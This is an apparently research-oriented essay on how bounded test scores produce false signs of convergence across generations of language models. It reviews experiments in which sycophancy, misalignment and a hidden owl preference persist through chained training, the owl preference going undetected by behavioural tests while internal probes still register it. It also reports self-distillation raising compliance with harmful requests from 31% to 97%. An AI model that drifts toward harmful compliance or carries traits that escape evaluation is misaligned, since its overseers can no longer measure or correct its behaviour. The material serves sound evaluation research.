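Another check needs no estimate of the noise. The analyst randomly splits the prompts in half, measures each model's level on one half and its change on the other, and sees whether high levels still precede falls. Luck on the first half cannot cause a fall on the second, because the halves have separate sampling errors.

For the ordinary regression, let V be the variance of the models' true scores and v the sampling variance. Let c be minus the covariance between true scores and the true changes that follow. Then

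k on the same prompts = (c + v)/(V + v)

k on separate halves = c/V

Noise in the first half spreads out the measured levels and weakens the slope, so in the second formula the analyst needs to divide by the covariance between the two halves' levels instead of the variance of one half's levels.

The table shows the results of both formulas for a large group of lineages. Half start at one true score and half at another, and every trait then moves up or down by 0.5 with equal probability. The full test has 500 prompts.

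| True starting scores | k on the same prompts | k on separate halves |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 95% and 99% | 0.03 | −0.10 |
| 98.5% and 99.5% | 0.37 | −0.12 |

The difference between the two columns is the effect of sampling noise. The scoring curve produces the effect that remains in the last column, making scores near 50% seem to converge and small shortfalls from 100% seem to grow. In the bottom row, more than a third of each deviation appears to vanish per generation under the ordinary regression, but the apparent pull changes sign when estimated using separate halves. In the middle row, noise and curvature almost cancel, so the ordinary estimate is close to zero although both distort it.

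The check removes only errors that are independent between the halves. A strict judge, an unusual system prompt or a lucky training seed affects both halves, so it can still produce a false pull. Using a different judge and wording for each half would help with the first two. The short-series error also remains if the analyst follows one lineage instead of comparing many.

Splitting the test also reduces precision. At a score of 99.5%, half of a 500-prompt test contains only about one failure on average, so the method needs many lineages or many repeated answers. If a pull remains on separate halves, it could come from the trait itself as well as the curve.

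## What experiments on chains of language models show

Published scores cover only one run of a lineage, from one starting point, and nobody can repeat that run. In an experiment, researchers can start many chains at different levels, run them for dozens of steps and add controls. Several groups have done so since 2024, but most scored the results on a bounded scale, so some of the convergence and stability they report could come from the scale.

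### Texts passed along a chain

Psychologists who study human culture have people retell a story one after another, as in the game of telephone. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, replaced the people with language models. The first model in a chain received a text written by a person, and each later one received its predecessor's output, for 50 steps. Every model in a chain had the same task: to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, or to continue it. Six models, three tasks, 20 starting texts and five random seeds gave 1,800 chains.

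At each step, software measured four properties of the text. Toxicity was a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that the text was rude or disrespectful. Positivity was scored from −1 to 1. The other two properties were reading difficulty, in years of schooling, and length, in characters.

For each combination of model, task and property, the researchers fitted a straight line to the final values plotted against the initial ones. The slope is 0 if every chain ends at the same value wherever it started, and 1 if chains keep their initial differences. The paper defines the strength of an attractor as 1 minus the slope, and its position as the value at which the line predicts no change. For example, a line with a slope of 0.2 and an intercept of 0.08 gives a strength of 0.8 and a position of 0.08/0.8 = 0.1.

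By this definition, every combination had an attractor. Continuing a text gave stronger attractors than taking inspiration from it, and rephrasing gave the weakest. Toxicity had stronger attractors than length, with a 95% credible interval of 0.24 to 0.47 for the difference in strength.

Some of the changes were dramatic. One starting text was a furious message to someone who had sneered at the writer's service in Vietnam. GPT-3.5 turned it into a calm note ending a friendship after rephrasing it 50 times, and into a message of condolence after 50 continuations.

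Every chain used the same frozen model throughout, so only the texts changed. The experiment therefore doesn't show a lineage of models returning to a fixed point. But anyone with scores for the first and last models of many lineages could use the same estimator, so its output when there is no attractor matters.

### The same estimator on a random walk

Perez and colleagues did not test their estimator on a random walk, but its result can be calculated from the slope formula for logistic scores. With σ = 0.5, chains that start near the midpoint have a slope of about 0.4 after 50 steps. The estimator would therefore show an attractor at 50% with a strength of about 0.6, even though nothing pulls the trait toward that value.

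The table extends this calculation to chains that start at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%. It also includes a steady fall in the trait and a real basin. None of these figures comes from the paper.

| Process over 50 steps | Strength | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk, σ = 0.25 | 0.24 | 50% |
| Random walk, σ = 0.5 | 0.49 | 50% |
| Random walk, σ = 1 | 0.72 | 50% |
| Steady fall of 0.2 per step | 1.00 | 0% |
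| Basin at 0.5%, retention of 0.9 per step | 1.00 | 0.5% |

A plain random walk does not fit the toxicity results. It would have put the attractor at 50%, but the scores quickly gathered in a narrow peak close to 0. Something lowered toxicity, as the example of the furious message illustrates.

The last two rows show why the estimator can't distinguish a steady fall from a real basin. In the steady fall, a text that starts at 90% stays 4.4 above one that starts at 10% in log-odds for all 50 steps, so the two never converge on that scale. Yet the estimator gives a perfect attractor at zero in both cases.

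On a bounded scale, larger steps in a random walk also produce a stronger apparent attractor. This matters for the finding about tasks, since a model has more freedom to change a text when continuing it than when rephrasing it. In a follow-up with Llama 3 8B, the researchers asked for changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical", and more freedom gave stronger attractors for every property except length. For toxicity and positivity, a random walk with larger steps would produce the same pattern. It would not explain the result for reading difficulty, which has no upper limit, so the effect of freedom is probably at least partly real.

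Limits alone don't explain why toxicity had the strongest attractors either. Positivity has limits at both ends, but its attractors were no stronger than those for difficulty (credible interval for the difference: −0.12 to 0.11). For toxicity, unlike positivity, nearly all the texts ended up against one of the limits.

The floor also makes the models look more alike than they may be. The credible intervals for differences between models in the toxicity attractor's position all lie within 0.8 percentage points of zero. Near the floor, however, a gap of half a point could be a sixfold difference, such as between rates of 0.1% and 0.6%.

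Two other details weaken the estimates of strength. The researchers chose only five of the 20 starting texts to cover the range of toxicity. The others were scientific abstracts and news articles, which are rarely rude, so a few hostile comments probably determine the toxicity slopes. A repeat with 100 texts gave similar results for one model. The positivity scores of both Llama 3 models also split into two peaks. A straight-line fit can give only one attractor, which may lie between the peaks, where few texts ended up. Either two separate basins or a random walk on a bounded scale could produce such peaks.

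As a check, the researchers estimated each attractor from the first ten steps and compared the prediction with the texts at step 50. A random walk would pass this check on position, because its false attractor is at 50% after any number of steps. The slopes would better distinguish a random walk from a constant pull. A random walk with σ = 0.5 has a slope near the midpoint of 0.69 after ten steps and 0.4 after 50. A constant pull that produced the same slope after ten steps would reduce it to 0.69⁵, or 0.16, after 50. The data are public, so anyone could make this comparison.

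### An owl preference over ten generations

In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs never mention it. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, studied whether such a trait lasts when the process repeats. They trained a copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, then had it continue 30,000 number sequences. After removing every answer that contained anything besides digits, spaces and simple punctuation, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. That copy produced the numbers for the next one, and so on for ten generations. The researchers ran three such chains.

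Two measures of the preference for owls used the same 20 prompts, each of which asked for a choice of animal. One was the share of answers that mentioned an owl. The other was an activation probe, which measures how far a model's internal state has moved from the original model's in the direction that owl training moves it. Probe readings have no built-in maximum.

The teachers mentioned an owl in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth, while the original model did not mention an owl in any of its 300 answers. The probe reading in the tenth generation was still 57.5% of the teachers' value. Both measures fell most at the first step, but that was the only step where the training data changed from sentences about owls to numbers. The later steps are therefore a better guide to what happens in a long chain.

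| | Generations 1–5 | Generations 5–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Owl rate: share retained per generation | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Probe: share retained per generation | 0.955 | 0.985 |
| Half-life implied by the owl rate | 5 generations | 10 generations |
| Half-life implied by the probe | 15 generations | 46 generations |

The retention figures are Vo and colleagues' averages, and the half-lives follow from them. In the same models, the trait appears to fade three to five times as fast when measured by the owl rate as when measured by the probe.

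The flattening of the logistic curve near the floor doesn't explain why the owl rate fell more slowly in later generations. In log-odds, which the paper doesn't calculate, the rate fell by about 0.26 per generation up to generation 5 and by 0.10 after it. If the decline had been steady in log-odds, the share retained would have dropped slightly, from 0.91 to 0.89, but it rose from 0.86 to 0.93. The slowdown might be due to chance, because each generation gave only 180 answers, and Vo and colleagues consider the owl rates too noisy to favour any particular shape.

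The decline in the probe's readings also slowed, although the probe has no floor that could cause this. The readings closely follow a power law in which each doubling of the number of generations lowers them by about 7%. Fitted to the first seven generations, the power law predicted 0.589, 0.582 and 0.575 for the last three, and the readings were 0.587, 0.583 and 0.575. If the power law continued to hold, the reading after a hundred generations would still be 45% of the teachers' value.

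Retention is not constant, as it would be in a simple basin. The design does build in some pull towards the original model, because every student starts as a fresh copy of it and a student that learned nothing would score zero.

Vo and colleagues also conclude that ten generations are too few to tell whether the rates decay slowly to zero or stop above it. A curve that levels off at 23% fits the owl rate somewhat better than one that falls to zero, but the last observed rate, 21.1%, is already below that level. The probe shows no sign of levelling off. The researchers also chose two of the three teachers because unusually large shares of their outputs survived the filter, so the rates may not be typical.

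### What the perfect scores and the zeros hid

In all, the researchers trained eight teachers with the same recipe and different random seeds. All eight mentioned an owl in every test answer, the highest possible score. But the share of their number sequences that survived the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%.

The number of usable examples largely determined what the next generation inherited. The worst teacher left only 444, and its first student hardly ever mentioned owls. When the researchers gave new students 444 examples from a better teacher, those students mentioned owls in 3.9% of answers, compared with 36.7% for a student that had the full set. How often the teachers themselves mentioned owls did not predict this.

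One possible cause is that some teachers' preference was so strong that it showed up in the number task. The three teachers whose lineages kept the trait mentioned owls 0, 5 and 13 times in 60 answers to number prompts, and 97%, 87% and 66% of their output survived. With only three teachers, that order could easily be due to chance. But two teachers that the researchers trained with more adjustable weights mentioned owls in 83% and 72% of their answers to number prompts. Only 15% and 6% of their output survived, and their students mentioned owls in 1.7% and 0% of answers.

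If the pattern holds more widely, the parents with the strongest preference have the children with the weakest preference. That would be real reversion caused by the filter, but the owl rate could not detect it among parents that all score 100%.

The floor of the scale concealed even more of the remaining preference. When the researchers removed Qwen's default system prompt, which had been in place during the lineages' training, the tenth-generation students did not mention an owl in any of 180 answers, while the original teachers still did so in 75 to 87% of theirs. Yet the probe remained positive on every prompt, at a little over a quarter of the teachers' value. Adding the internal difference between a student and the original model to the original model's activations made it mention owls in 19% of answers, again without a system prompt. The same procedure with a control lineage that had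 never had the preference produced no mentions of owls.

Without the system prompt, the first generation scored only 1.1%, and the fifth scored 0.6%. Someone who tested the lineages only without the prompt would conclude that they had returned to normal in one step and stayed there.

However, a positive probe reading does not prove a preference. In the lineage of the teacher with 444 examples, the probe still read 15 to 18% of the teacher's value under the default prompt. But adding that lineage's internal difference to the original model produced no owls at the doses reported for the other lineages.

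### Models trained on their own outputs

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, 2026) tested whether a tendency grows when models train on text that openly expresses it. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. They gave each starting model one of seven traits, including sycophancy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism about luck and a general "misalignment" shown in bad advice. They then trained each new model on its predecessor's outputs. A judge model rated the trait from 1 to 100 in the models' answers to 12 prompts.

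When new models learned by imitating chat answers or documents, the trait usually faded or stayed level. With enough data, one trait persisted for at least 20 rounds without growing. The researchers counted a run as amplification if, in the fourth round or later, its score rose at least 15 points above that of the first trained model. In the document experiments, 12 of 270 runs met this criterion.

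A rise of 15 points is harder at some points on the scale than at others. The researchers prepared seed models to pass scores of 5, 20, 40, 60 and 80. Treating the ratings as percentages, a simplification the paper doesn't make, gives the increase in log-odds needed to raise each starting score by 15 points.

| Seed model's score | Score that counts as amplification | Rise needed in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
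| 5 | 20 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 35 | 0.8 |
| 40 | 55 | 0.6 |
| 60 | 75 | 0.7 |
| 80 | 95 | 1.6 |
| 86 | 101 | impossible |

The criterion is therefore about two and a half times as strict at 5 or 80 as it is at 40. A seed model that scores above 85 can never count as amplified, even if its successors become far more extreme, so the true share of growing traits could be higher than 12 in 270. But this can't explain the runs in which a trait faded, since a score near the ceiling can still fall a long way.

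The researchers also used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make one answer in a pair more likely and the other less likely. They trained each new model to favour its predecessor's answers over the original model's. When training continued from the predecessor's weights, some traits grew reliably, and some runs ended at an extreme. Scores for luck and for bliss (a mystical and effusive tone) stayed close to the original model's at first, then climbed and levelled off.

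A steady trend can produce all three stages. If a trait starts at a score of 2% and its log-odds rise by 1 each round, the next eight scores are 5, 13, 29, 53, 75, 89, 96 and 98%. The lineage would seem to stay in one basin, leave it and settle in another, even though the log-odds rose by the same amount each round.

Roe and colleagues conclude that successive models can differ even when their trait scores don't show it. In one version of their DPO experiment, each new model learned to prefer its predecessor's answers to those of the model before that. Such training can strengthen a trait only if the two earlier models already differ in it. In the early rounds, their scores were almost the same, yet the trait later grew stronger.

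The judge scores were no more informative at the top of the scale. In one imitation experiment, a lineage scored near the maximum for luck by the final round, when its answers were mostly repeated emojis. The judge could not have rated any further change higher. Measures with a wider range still detected change. For example, average sentence length collapsed by the fourth round in DPO runs that the judge still rated as fairly coherent.

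The flat scores alone don't show that further training did nothing. The comparison between training methods is stronger evidence, because the same judge scored all the models on the same scale. When DPO restarted from the original model each round instead of continuing from the previous round's model, growth mostly disappeared. In the one setting where the score rose, it stopped rising after the second round. If both sets of lineages had been following the same path, the scale would have flattened their scores in the same way.

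Restarting each generation from the original model seems to hold a trait near that model's level, as it did in the owl lineages. The developers cause this pull by choosing where training starts. It brings a lineage back to good behaviour only if the original model behaved well, and it doesn't show that any model corrects its successors. Continuing from the predecessor's weights doesn't necessarily amplify a trait, since the researchers found no significant amplification when they trained one model continuously on its own documents.

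Growth was also hard to repeat. The researchers took imitation runs in which a trait had grown and ran them again with new random seeds. With the same seed model, 43 of 170 repeats showed growth. When they also retrained the seed model, only 1 of 170 did. Part of this drop is expected because the researchers repeated only runs that had happened to grow. Another part came from differences in how the seed models trained. For hopelessness, adding two training examples could raise a seed model's score from above 40 to above 80, and many retrained seed models never acquired the trait.

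### From 31% to 97% compliance

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) reports the largest movement away from alignment in these experiments. In self-distillation, one copy of a model teaches another. The teacher sees an extra cue, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers without seeing the cue. After each update, the student becomes the next teacher.

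The researchers used a harmless cue, such as the word "Excellent", and 20 harmful prompts, all of which the original models refused or answered safely. On SORRY-Bench, a separate set of 440 unsafe questions, compliance rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 94% for Microsoft's Phi-4 14B. Scores for mathematics and following instructions did not fall.

Flattening of the scale can't have created this rise, which was about 4.3 in log-odds for Qwen3. The rise depended on updating the teacher, since compliance did not increase when the researchers kept the original model as the teacher throughout. The direction of the change also depends on the cue, because compliance fell or stayed about the same when the cue was "Do not help with my request".

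If compliance then stayed at 97% for many more rounds, that would show that the model was giving harmful answers to nearly all such questions, which is what matters when deciding whether to release it, but not that the model had stopped changing. At 97%, it refuses about 13 of the 440 questions. Another rise of 4.3 in log-odds would take compliance to 99.96%, or less than one expected refusal.

Other measurements suggest that the models would keep changing during such a plateau. The distance between each model's word probabilities and the original model's kept growing during training, mostly in the first few words of an answer. After enough training, the models produced broken text, such as repetitions of the cue. If the judge counted such text as refusal, measured compliance would drop, and the lineage would seem to be recovering.

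The published figures don't show whether there was a plateau, because they come from the best-scoring stage of training. The researchers left out models with more than 5% broken answers, then picked the stage at which the remaining models scored highest on held-out questions from two tests.

StrongREJECT, the other test, rates how harmful an answer is, and its scores were further below the maximum. When three quarters of the training prompts were harmful, Qwen3 scored 88% on SORRY-Bench and 41% on StrongREJECT. When half were harmful, it scored 84% and 52%. Which model ended up worse therefore depends on the test, and if scores levelled off on one test, that would not imply they had levelled off on the other.

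The experiment is a counterexample to any claim that models which refuse harmful requests will stay safe when they train on their own safe answers. It is weaker evidence against Christiano's version of the basin, because these models did not help design or check the training.

### Theories with real fixed points

Two theoretical papers predict that repeated distillation has fixed points that do not depend on the scale. Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, consider a model that either answers or refuses. Its reliability R is the probability that it answers an ordinary request, and its safety S is the probability that it refuses a hazardous one. In their theory,

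logit(R) + logit(S) = K

K measures how well the model tells the two kinds of request apart, and it has no upper or lower limit. A model that is right 85% of the time on both has a K of about 3.5.

Each new student loses a share a of its teacher's K, for instance because it is smaller, and regains some by learning from the teacher with strength γ. For students with no overall leaning towards answering or refusing, the equation in the paper simplifies to

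change in K per generation = −aK + 4γ·tanh(K/4)

The second term cannot exceed 4γ, while the loss grows in proportion to K. If γ is larger than a, K therefore settles where the two balance. With a = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, K settles at about 7.7, which corresponds to 97.9% on both reliability and safety. Near that level, a deviation shrinks by only about 4% per generation, so halving it would take about 16 generations. If a is larger than γ, the only fixed point is K = 0, where the model cannot distinguish hazardous requests from ordinary ones.

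A third pattern can occur when students lean strongly towards answering or refusing. K then persists only if the first teacher's K is above a threshold, and otherwise decays to zero. The threshold is the edge of a basin of attraction, as in Christiano's argument, but here the basin results from the balance between forgetting and imitation rather than from a wish to be corrected.

Du and colleagues compare the first equation with results from a published experiment in which other researchers varied how readily a model refused. K stayed close to 3.47 as refusal varied, which supports the trade-off between reliability and safety. The experiment had no chain of students, so it does not test the prediction about generations. A safety score that levelled off along such a chain would support that prediction only weakly, because if K doubled from 7.7 to 15.4 instead of settling, the score would rise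 only from 97.9% to 99.95%. Researchers would need to track K across generations, using enough prompts to measure both failure rates accurately.

Yi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Reliability-Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation*, extend the theory to any strength of learning from the teacher. They analyse lineages in which every student starts from the same initial state and lineages in which that state changes between generations. When it changes, they predict a sharp transition between losing the ability to recognise hazardous requests and passing it on stably. Roe and colleagues also found that each generation's starting point matters, but they measured the strength of single traits, so their experiments can't locate this transition.

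## Transforming a bounded score

Several of the false pulls described so far disappear when an analyst converts the scores to log-odds. For example, two lineages that seem to converge at 95% and 99% turn out to be exactly as far apart as before. But the scores in those examples came from a logistic curve, so the log-odds were bound to recover the trait. With real tests, the conversion isn't guaranteed to do so.

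### Undoing the curve

If F is the response function, the expected score is y = F(θ), and the inverse function F⁻¹ turns that score back into θ. A random walk in the trait therefore stays a random walk after this transformation. Any other transformation g produces g(F(θ)), and it removes the false pull only if the result is a straight line in θ. If the result is curved, the curvature creates a false pull just as the scoring curve does.

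On a logistic test with difficulty b and steepness a, the log-odds are a(θ − b), so the logit works even if a and b are unknown. A lineage that retains 80% of each deviation will show a retention of 0.8 on both easy and hard tests.

The shape of F depends on the prompts. If each prompt has a threshold and a model passes whenever its trait θ exceeds that threshold, the score is the share of thresholds below θ. Normally distributed thresholds therefore make F a cumulative normal curve, and other distributions give other curves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts AI models and benchmarks on a common scale, uses a logistic curve as a simple approximation. The curve's steepness reflects how widely the tasks in a benchmark vary in difficulty.

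### Five scales compared

Besides the logit, analysts commonly use the probit (the inverse of the normal distribution function), the arcsine of the square root of the score, and the logarithm of the failure rate, with its sign reversed here so that higher is better. The table lists the expected change per generation on each scale, as a percentage of a typical step on that scale, for small steps. The true curve is logistic, and the trait follows a random walk with σ = 0.5.

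| Scale | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | +20 | 0 | −20 | −24.5 |
| Arcsine square root | +10 | 0 | −10 | −12 |
| Probit | +3.6 | 0 | −3.6 | −2.9 |
| Log failure rate | +22.5 | +12.5 | +2.5 | +0.3 |
| Logit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The log failure rate is nearly as good as the logit for a lineage that stays above 95%. Near the floor, it is no better than the raw score, because −log(1 − y) nearly equals y when y is small.

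The arcsine removes exactly half of the false pull at every level. It is meant to even out sampling error across scores. The slope of arcsin √y is 1/(2√(y(1 − y))), and multiplying the sampling variance, y(1 − y)/n, by the square of that slope gives the approximate variance of the transformed score, 1/(4n), which is the same at every score. Warton and Hui (2011), in *The arcsine is asinine*, found that 20 of 51 ecology papers on proportions used this transformation. They also point out that the approximation typically works badly near 0 and 1. Most alignment scores lie in those ranges.

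The arcsine also has a ceiling, at π/2 or about 1.57. Near it, the remaining distance is about √(1 − y). If steady improvement halves the failure rate each generation, that distance shrinks by 29% per generation, so a regression would give a k of 0.29 and a fixed point at 1.57. Extrapolation is even less reliable. A trend line that rises by 0.1 per generation from a score of 99% predicts 100% for the next model and 99% for the one after, because the sine function decreases beyond π/2. Warton and Hui found this problem in data on leaf damage, where an arcsine model predicted the same loss for leaves that took 5 days to expand as for leaves that took 19, although the fitted relationship was increasing.

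*Is the ArcSine transformation so asinine in the end?*, a reply to Warton and Hui, correctly objects that the logit exaggerates differences in variance. With 500 prompts, the sampling error of the logit is about 0.09 at a score of 50% and 0.45 at 99%. The logit straightens the curve, but a lucky score still tends to be followed by a lower one. For scores that count passes, Warton and Hui recommend logistic regression, which models the counts directly and so allows for their uneven precision. They add a random term if the results vary more than the number of trials would explain.

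### If the true curve is normal

If the response function were a cumulative normal curve, the probit would be exact and the logit would be wrong. The error is clearest near the ceiling. At a high trait level θ, the failure rate is about e^(−θ) on a logistic test and about e^(−θ²/2)/(θ√(2π)) on a normal one. The normal rate falls much faster as θ rises.

If the true curve is logistic, the probit x of the score satisfies x²/2 ≈ θ, apart from a term that changes slowly. x then grows roughly like √(2θ), so equal steps in the trait look smaller and smaller as θ increases. If the true curve is normal, the logit of the score is about θ²/2 + log(θ√(2π)), and equal steps look larger and larger.

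| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic truth: trait | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Probit of the score | 1.18 | 2.10 | 2.81 | 3.40 |
| Normal truth: trait | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Logit of the score | 1.67 | 3.76 | 6.61 | 10.36 |

A steadily improving lineage would appear to slow towards a fixed point in the second row and to accelerate in the last. The errors are smaller for a random walk. As the first table shows, the probit leaves a false pull of about 3% of a typical step at high scores. When the truth is normal and σ is 0.3 (roughly 0.5 on the logistic scale), the logit creates a false push of 4 to 5% of a step away from the midpoint. A regression would then give a slightly negative k, as if deviations tended to grow.

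It is hard to choose between the two scales by how well they fit. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 published scores for 84 AI models on 133 benchmarks, hid some of the scores, and tried to predict the hidden ones using each of seven transformations. With their main method, the logit and the probit both gave a median error of 4.62 points. The corresponding logistic and normal curves are nearly the same through the middle of the scale, where most of the evidence lies, but they differ in the tails. If the curves have equal slopes at the midpoint, a trait value of 6 on the logit scale means a failure rate of 0.25% on the logistic curve and 0.0085% on the normal one. That is a 29-fold difference in failure rate between scores a quarter of a point apart.

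### Perfect scores on a finite test

The logit of 100% is infinite, so analysts adjust it. The usual correction for x passes out of n prompts adds half a pass and half a failure:

log((x + ½)/(n − x + ½))

With a perfect score, x = n, this equals log(2n + 1), which is about 6.0 for 200 prompts and 6.9 for 500. The transformed score therefore has a ceiling again, and making the test ten times as long raises it by only 2.3.

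Like the average original score, the average corrected logit flattens out before it reaches its limit. The next table shows the corrected logit averaged over chance variation in the number of failures, assuming a logistic test with 200 prompts.

| True trait | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 3.6 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| Average corrected logit | 4.0 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |

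The correction works well while a few failures are likely. Once they no longer are, a trait that rises by one unit per generation seems to converge on 6.0.

Other corrections move the ceiling without removing it. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) describes a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems and replaces each score p with 0.998p + 0.001 before taking the logit. This keeps the result between about −6.9 and 6.9, so even a model with full marks on every problem would get a finite ability estimate. The half-count correction gives the same limit for a test with 499 prompts.

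The size of the correction is partly a matter of convention. Gart, Pettigrew and Thomas (1985), in *The Effect of Bias, Variance-Estimation, Skewness and Kurtosis of the Empirical Logit*, showed that adding or subtracting a half doesn't always reduce bias. On 200 prompts, going from one failure to none raises the logit by 1.1 if the analyst adds a half to each count, by 1.6 with a quarter and by 0.7 with one. An apparent surge or stall at the end of a lineage may therefore come from the choice of constant. Warton and Hui found that the constant hardly affected their conclusions but could change the estimated slopes, so it could also change the contraction rate, which is a slope.

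No formula can recover information that the test didn't collect. If a model passes all 200 prompts, its failure rate is below 1.5% with 95% confidence, so on a logistic test of difficulty 0 the trait is above 4.2. The result sets no upper limit on the trait, so an analyst who enters 6.0 in the regression is adding information that didn't come from the test.

### Wrong labels and wrong verdicts

A test can also have a ceiling below 100%. If 3% of the prompts are mislabeled, for example because their labels mark a safe answer as harmful, a perfect model scores 97%. The logit of 0.97 is about 3.5, so the transformed scores of an improving lineage level off there, however many prompts the test has.

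Errors of this size are common. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked by hand every question that at least one leading model got wrong in 15 older benchmarks. They report errors in about 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which leading models scored about 95%. In most of the benchmarks, faulty questions accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. But on most of the cleaned-up benchmarks, no model had a perfect score, so the faulty questions had been concealing real mistakes.

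Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels statistically, using the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions. They fitted a logistic curve with a floor c and a ceiling d to each question:

probability of matching the label = c + (d − c)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The method flags a question if stronger models are less likely to agree with its label. It flagged 5% of questions overall and 4 to 7% in the safety categories. Those categories mostly ask a model to pick the better of two answers, so they test its judgement more than its conduct. A flag may result from human or machine error, but a very hard question can produce the same pattern.

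If the analyst knows the floor and ceiling of the whole test, the correction is simple. The share of the usable range that a model has covered is (y − c)/(d − c), and the logit of that share is

log((y − c)/(d − y))

It is hard to know d precisely enough. Suppose the trait rises by one unit per generation and 3% of labels are reversed, so the true floor is 3% and the true ceiling is 97%.

| True trait | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
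|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 85.8% | 92.5% | 95.3% | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| Logit without correction | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Corrected, ceiling set at 98% | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Corrected, ceiling set at 97% | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Corrected, ceiling set at 96.8% | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 8.0 |

A ceiling set one point too high leaves much of the false convergence in place. A ceiling set 0.2 points too low makes the lineage seem to accelerate, and the logit is undefined for any score above it. With 500 prompts, the sampling error at these scores is about 0.8 points, which is too large to estimate the ceiling to within 0.2 points from the scores alone.

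Published comparisons are just as sensitive to the assumed maximum score. *Section 8*, an outside summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model gave harmless responses to 97.84% of harmful requests, compared with about 99.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. The gap is about 1.0 in log-odds if a perfect model would score 100%, but 1.7 if strict grading limited a perfect model to 99.5%.

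A judge model's mistakes have the same effect as wrong labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the correction. The floor is the share of bad answers that the judge passes, and the ceiling is the share of good answers that it passes. People label a sample of answers to estimate both. In the paper's example, the floor is 30% and the ceiling is 90%, so the recorded score lies 40% of the way from the true score to 75%. The judge compresses every generation's score in the same way, so it doesn't pull one generation back relative to the last, even though the equation looks like the one for mean reversion. The problem arises when someone applies a logit that assumes limits of 0 and 100% instead of the judge's floor and ceiling.

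Estimating the limits takes many labelled answers. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labelled answers give a confidence interval about 10 points wide for the corrected score. An interval one point wide would need roughly a hundred times as many.

The limits may also differ between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that any error in them grows in proportion to 1/J, where J is the distance between floor and ceiling. On a set of biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Applying one calibration to two models can therefore distort the comparison badly, and in one of Fiedler's cases the less accurate model was ranked first with high confidence. In some of his simulations, the corrected comparison was worse than the uncorrected one. An analyst following a lineage would need to recalibrate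 the judge for every generation.

Wrong labels don't limit every model's score equally. Land and Bikel found that one model trained to rate other models' answers matched 78% of the labels they had flagged as wrong, while similar models matched 38%. The first model may have been trained on the test data or on data built to resemble it. If so, a score above the ceiling would indicate contamination rather than a better model.

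### Averaging before transforming

Even if every prompt has a logistic curve, the average over easy and hard prompts usually doesn't. Suppose 90% of the prompts have difficulty 0 and 10% have difficulty 6.

| Trait | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 45% | 79% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| Logit of the average | −0.20 | 1.35 | 2.15 | 2.90 | 4.39 |
| Rise since the previous column | – | 1.55 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.49 |

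The trait rises by 2 each time, but the logit rises more slowly once the model passes most of the easy prompts, then faster again when it starts passing the hard ones. A lineage with a constant trend would seem to level off near 90% and then start rising again.

Transforming each group's score before averaging solves this. The easy prompts have a logit of θ and the hard ones a logit of θ − 6, so any fixed weighted average of the two is a straight line in θ. But each group has fewer prompts than the full set, which lowers the ceiling of the corrected logit. Splitting 500 prompts into five equal groups lowers it from 6.9 to 5.3 in each group, so the method works only if the groups still contain failures.

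When results for individual prompts are available, it is better to fit a curve to each prompt and estimate the trait from all the prompts together. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) does this for general abilities, because plain accuracy counts hard and easy questions equally. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), which studies how models perform as the number of instructions grows, uses a logistic model that gives each request its own random shift, then averages over the shifts to get an overall success rate. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) instead applies a curve designed for single questions to whole benchmarks, and acknowledges that this requires simplifying assumptions.

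### Ratings from 1 to 10

Rescaling judge ratings to run from 0 to 1 and taking the logit assumes that each extra point represents the same share of the scale, but judges don't use scales so evenly. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that model judges often rated preferred answers above 8 out of 10, rated rejected answers only slightly lower, and produced frequent ties.

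*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) explains the standard alternative, the graded response model. The judge forms an impression of an answer, which is the answer's true quality plus some noise, and reports the band into which the impression falls. The bands can have any width. For a judge with sharpness α and thresholds β₂ < β₃ < …, the model is

probability of a rating of k or more = 1/(1 + e^(−(αθ − βₖ)))

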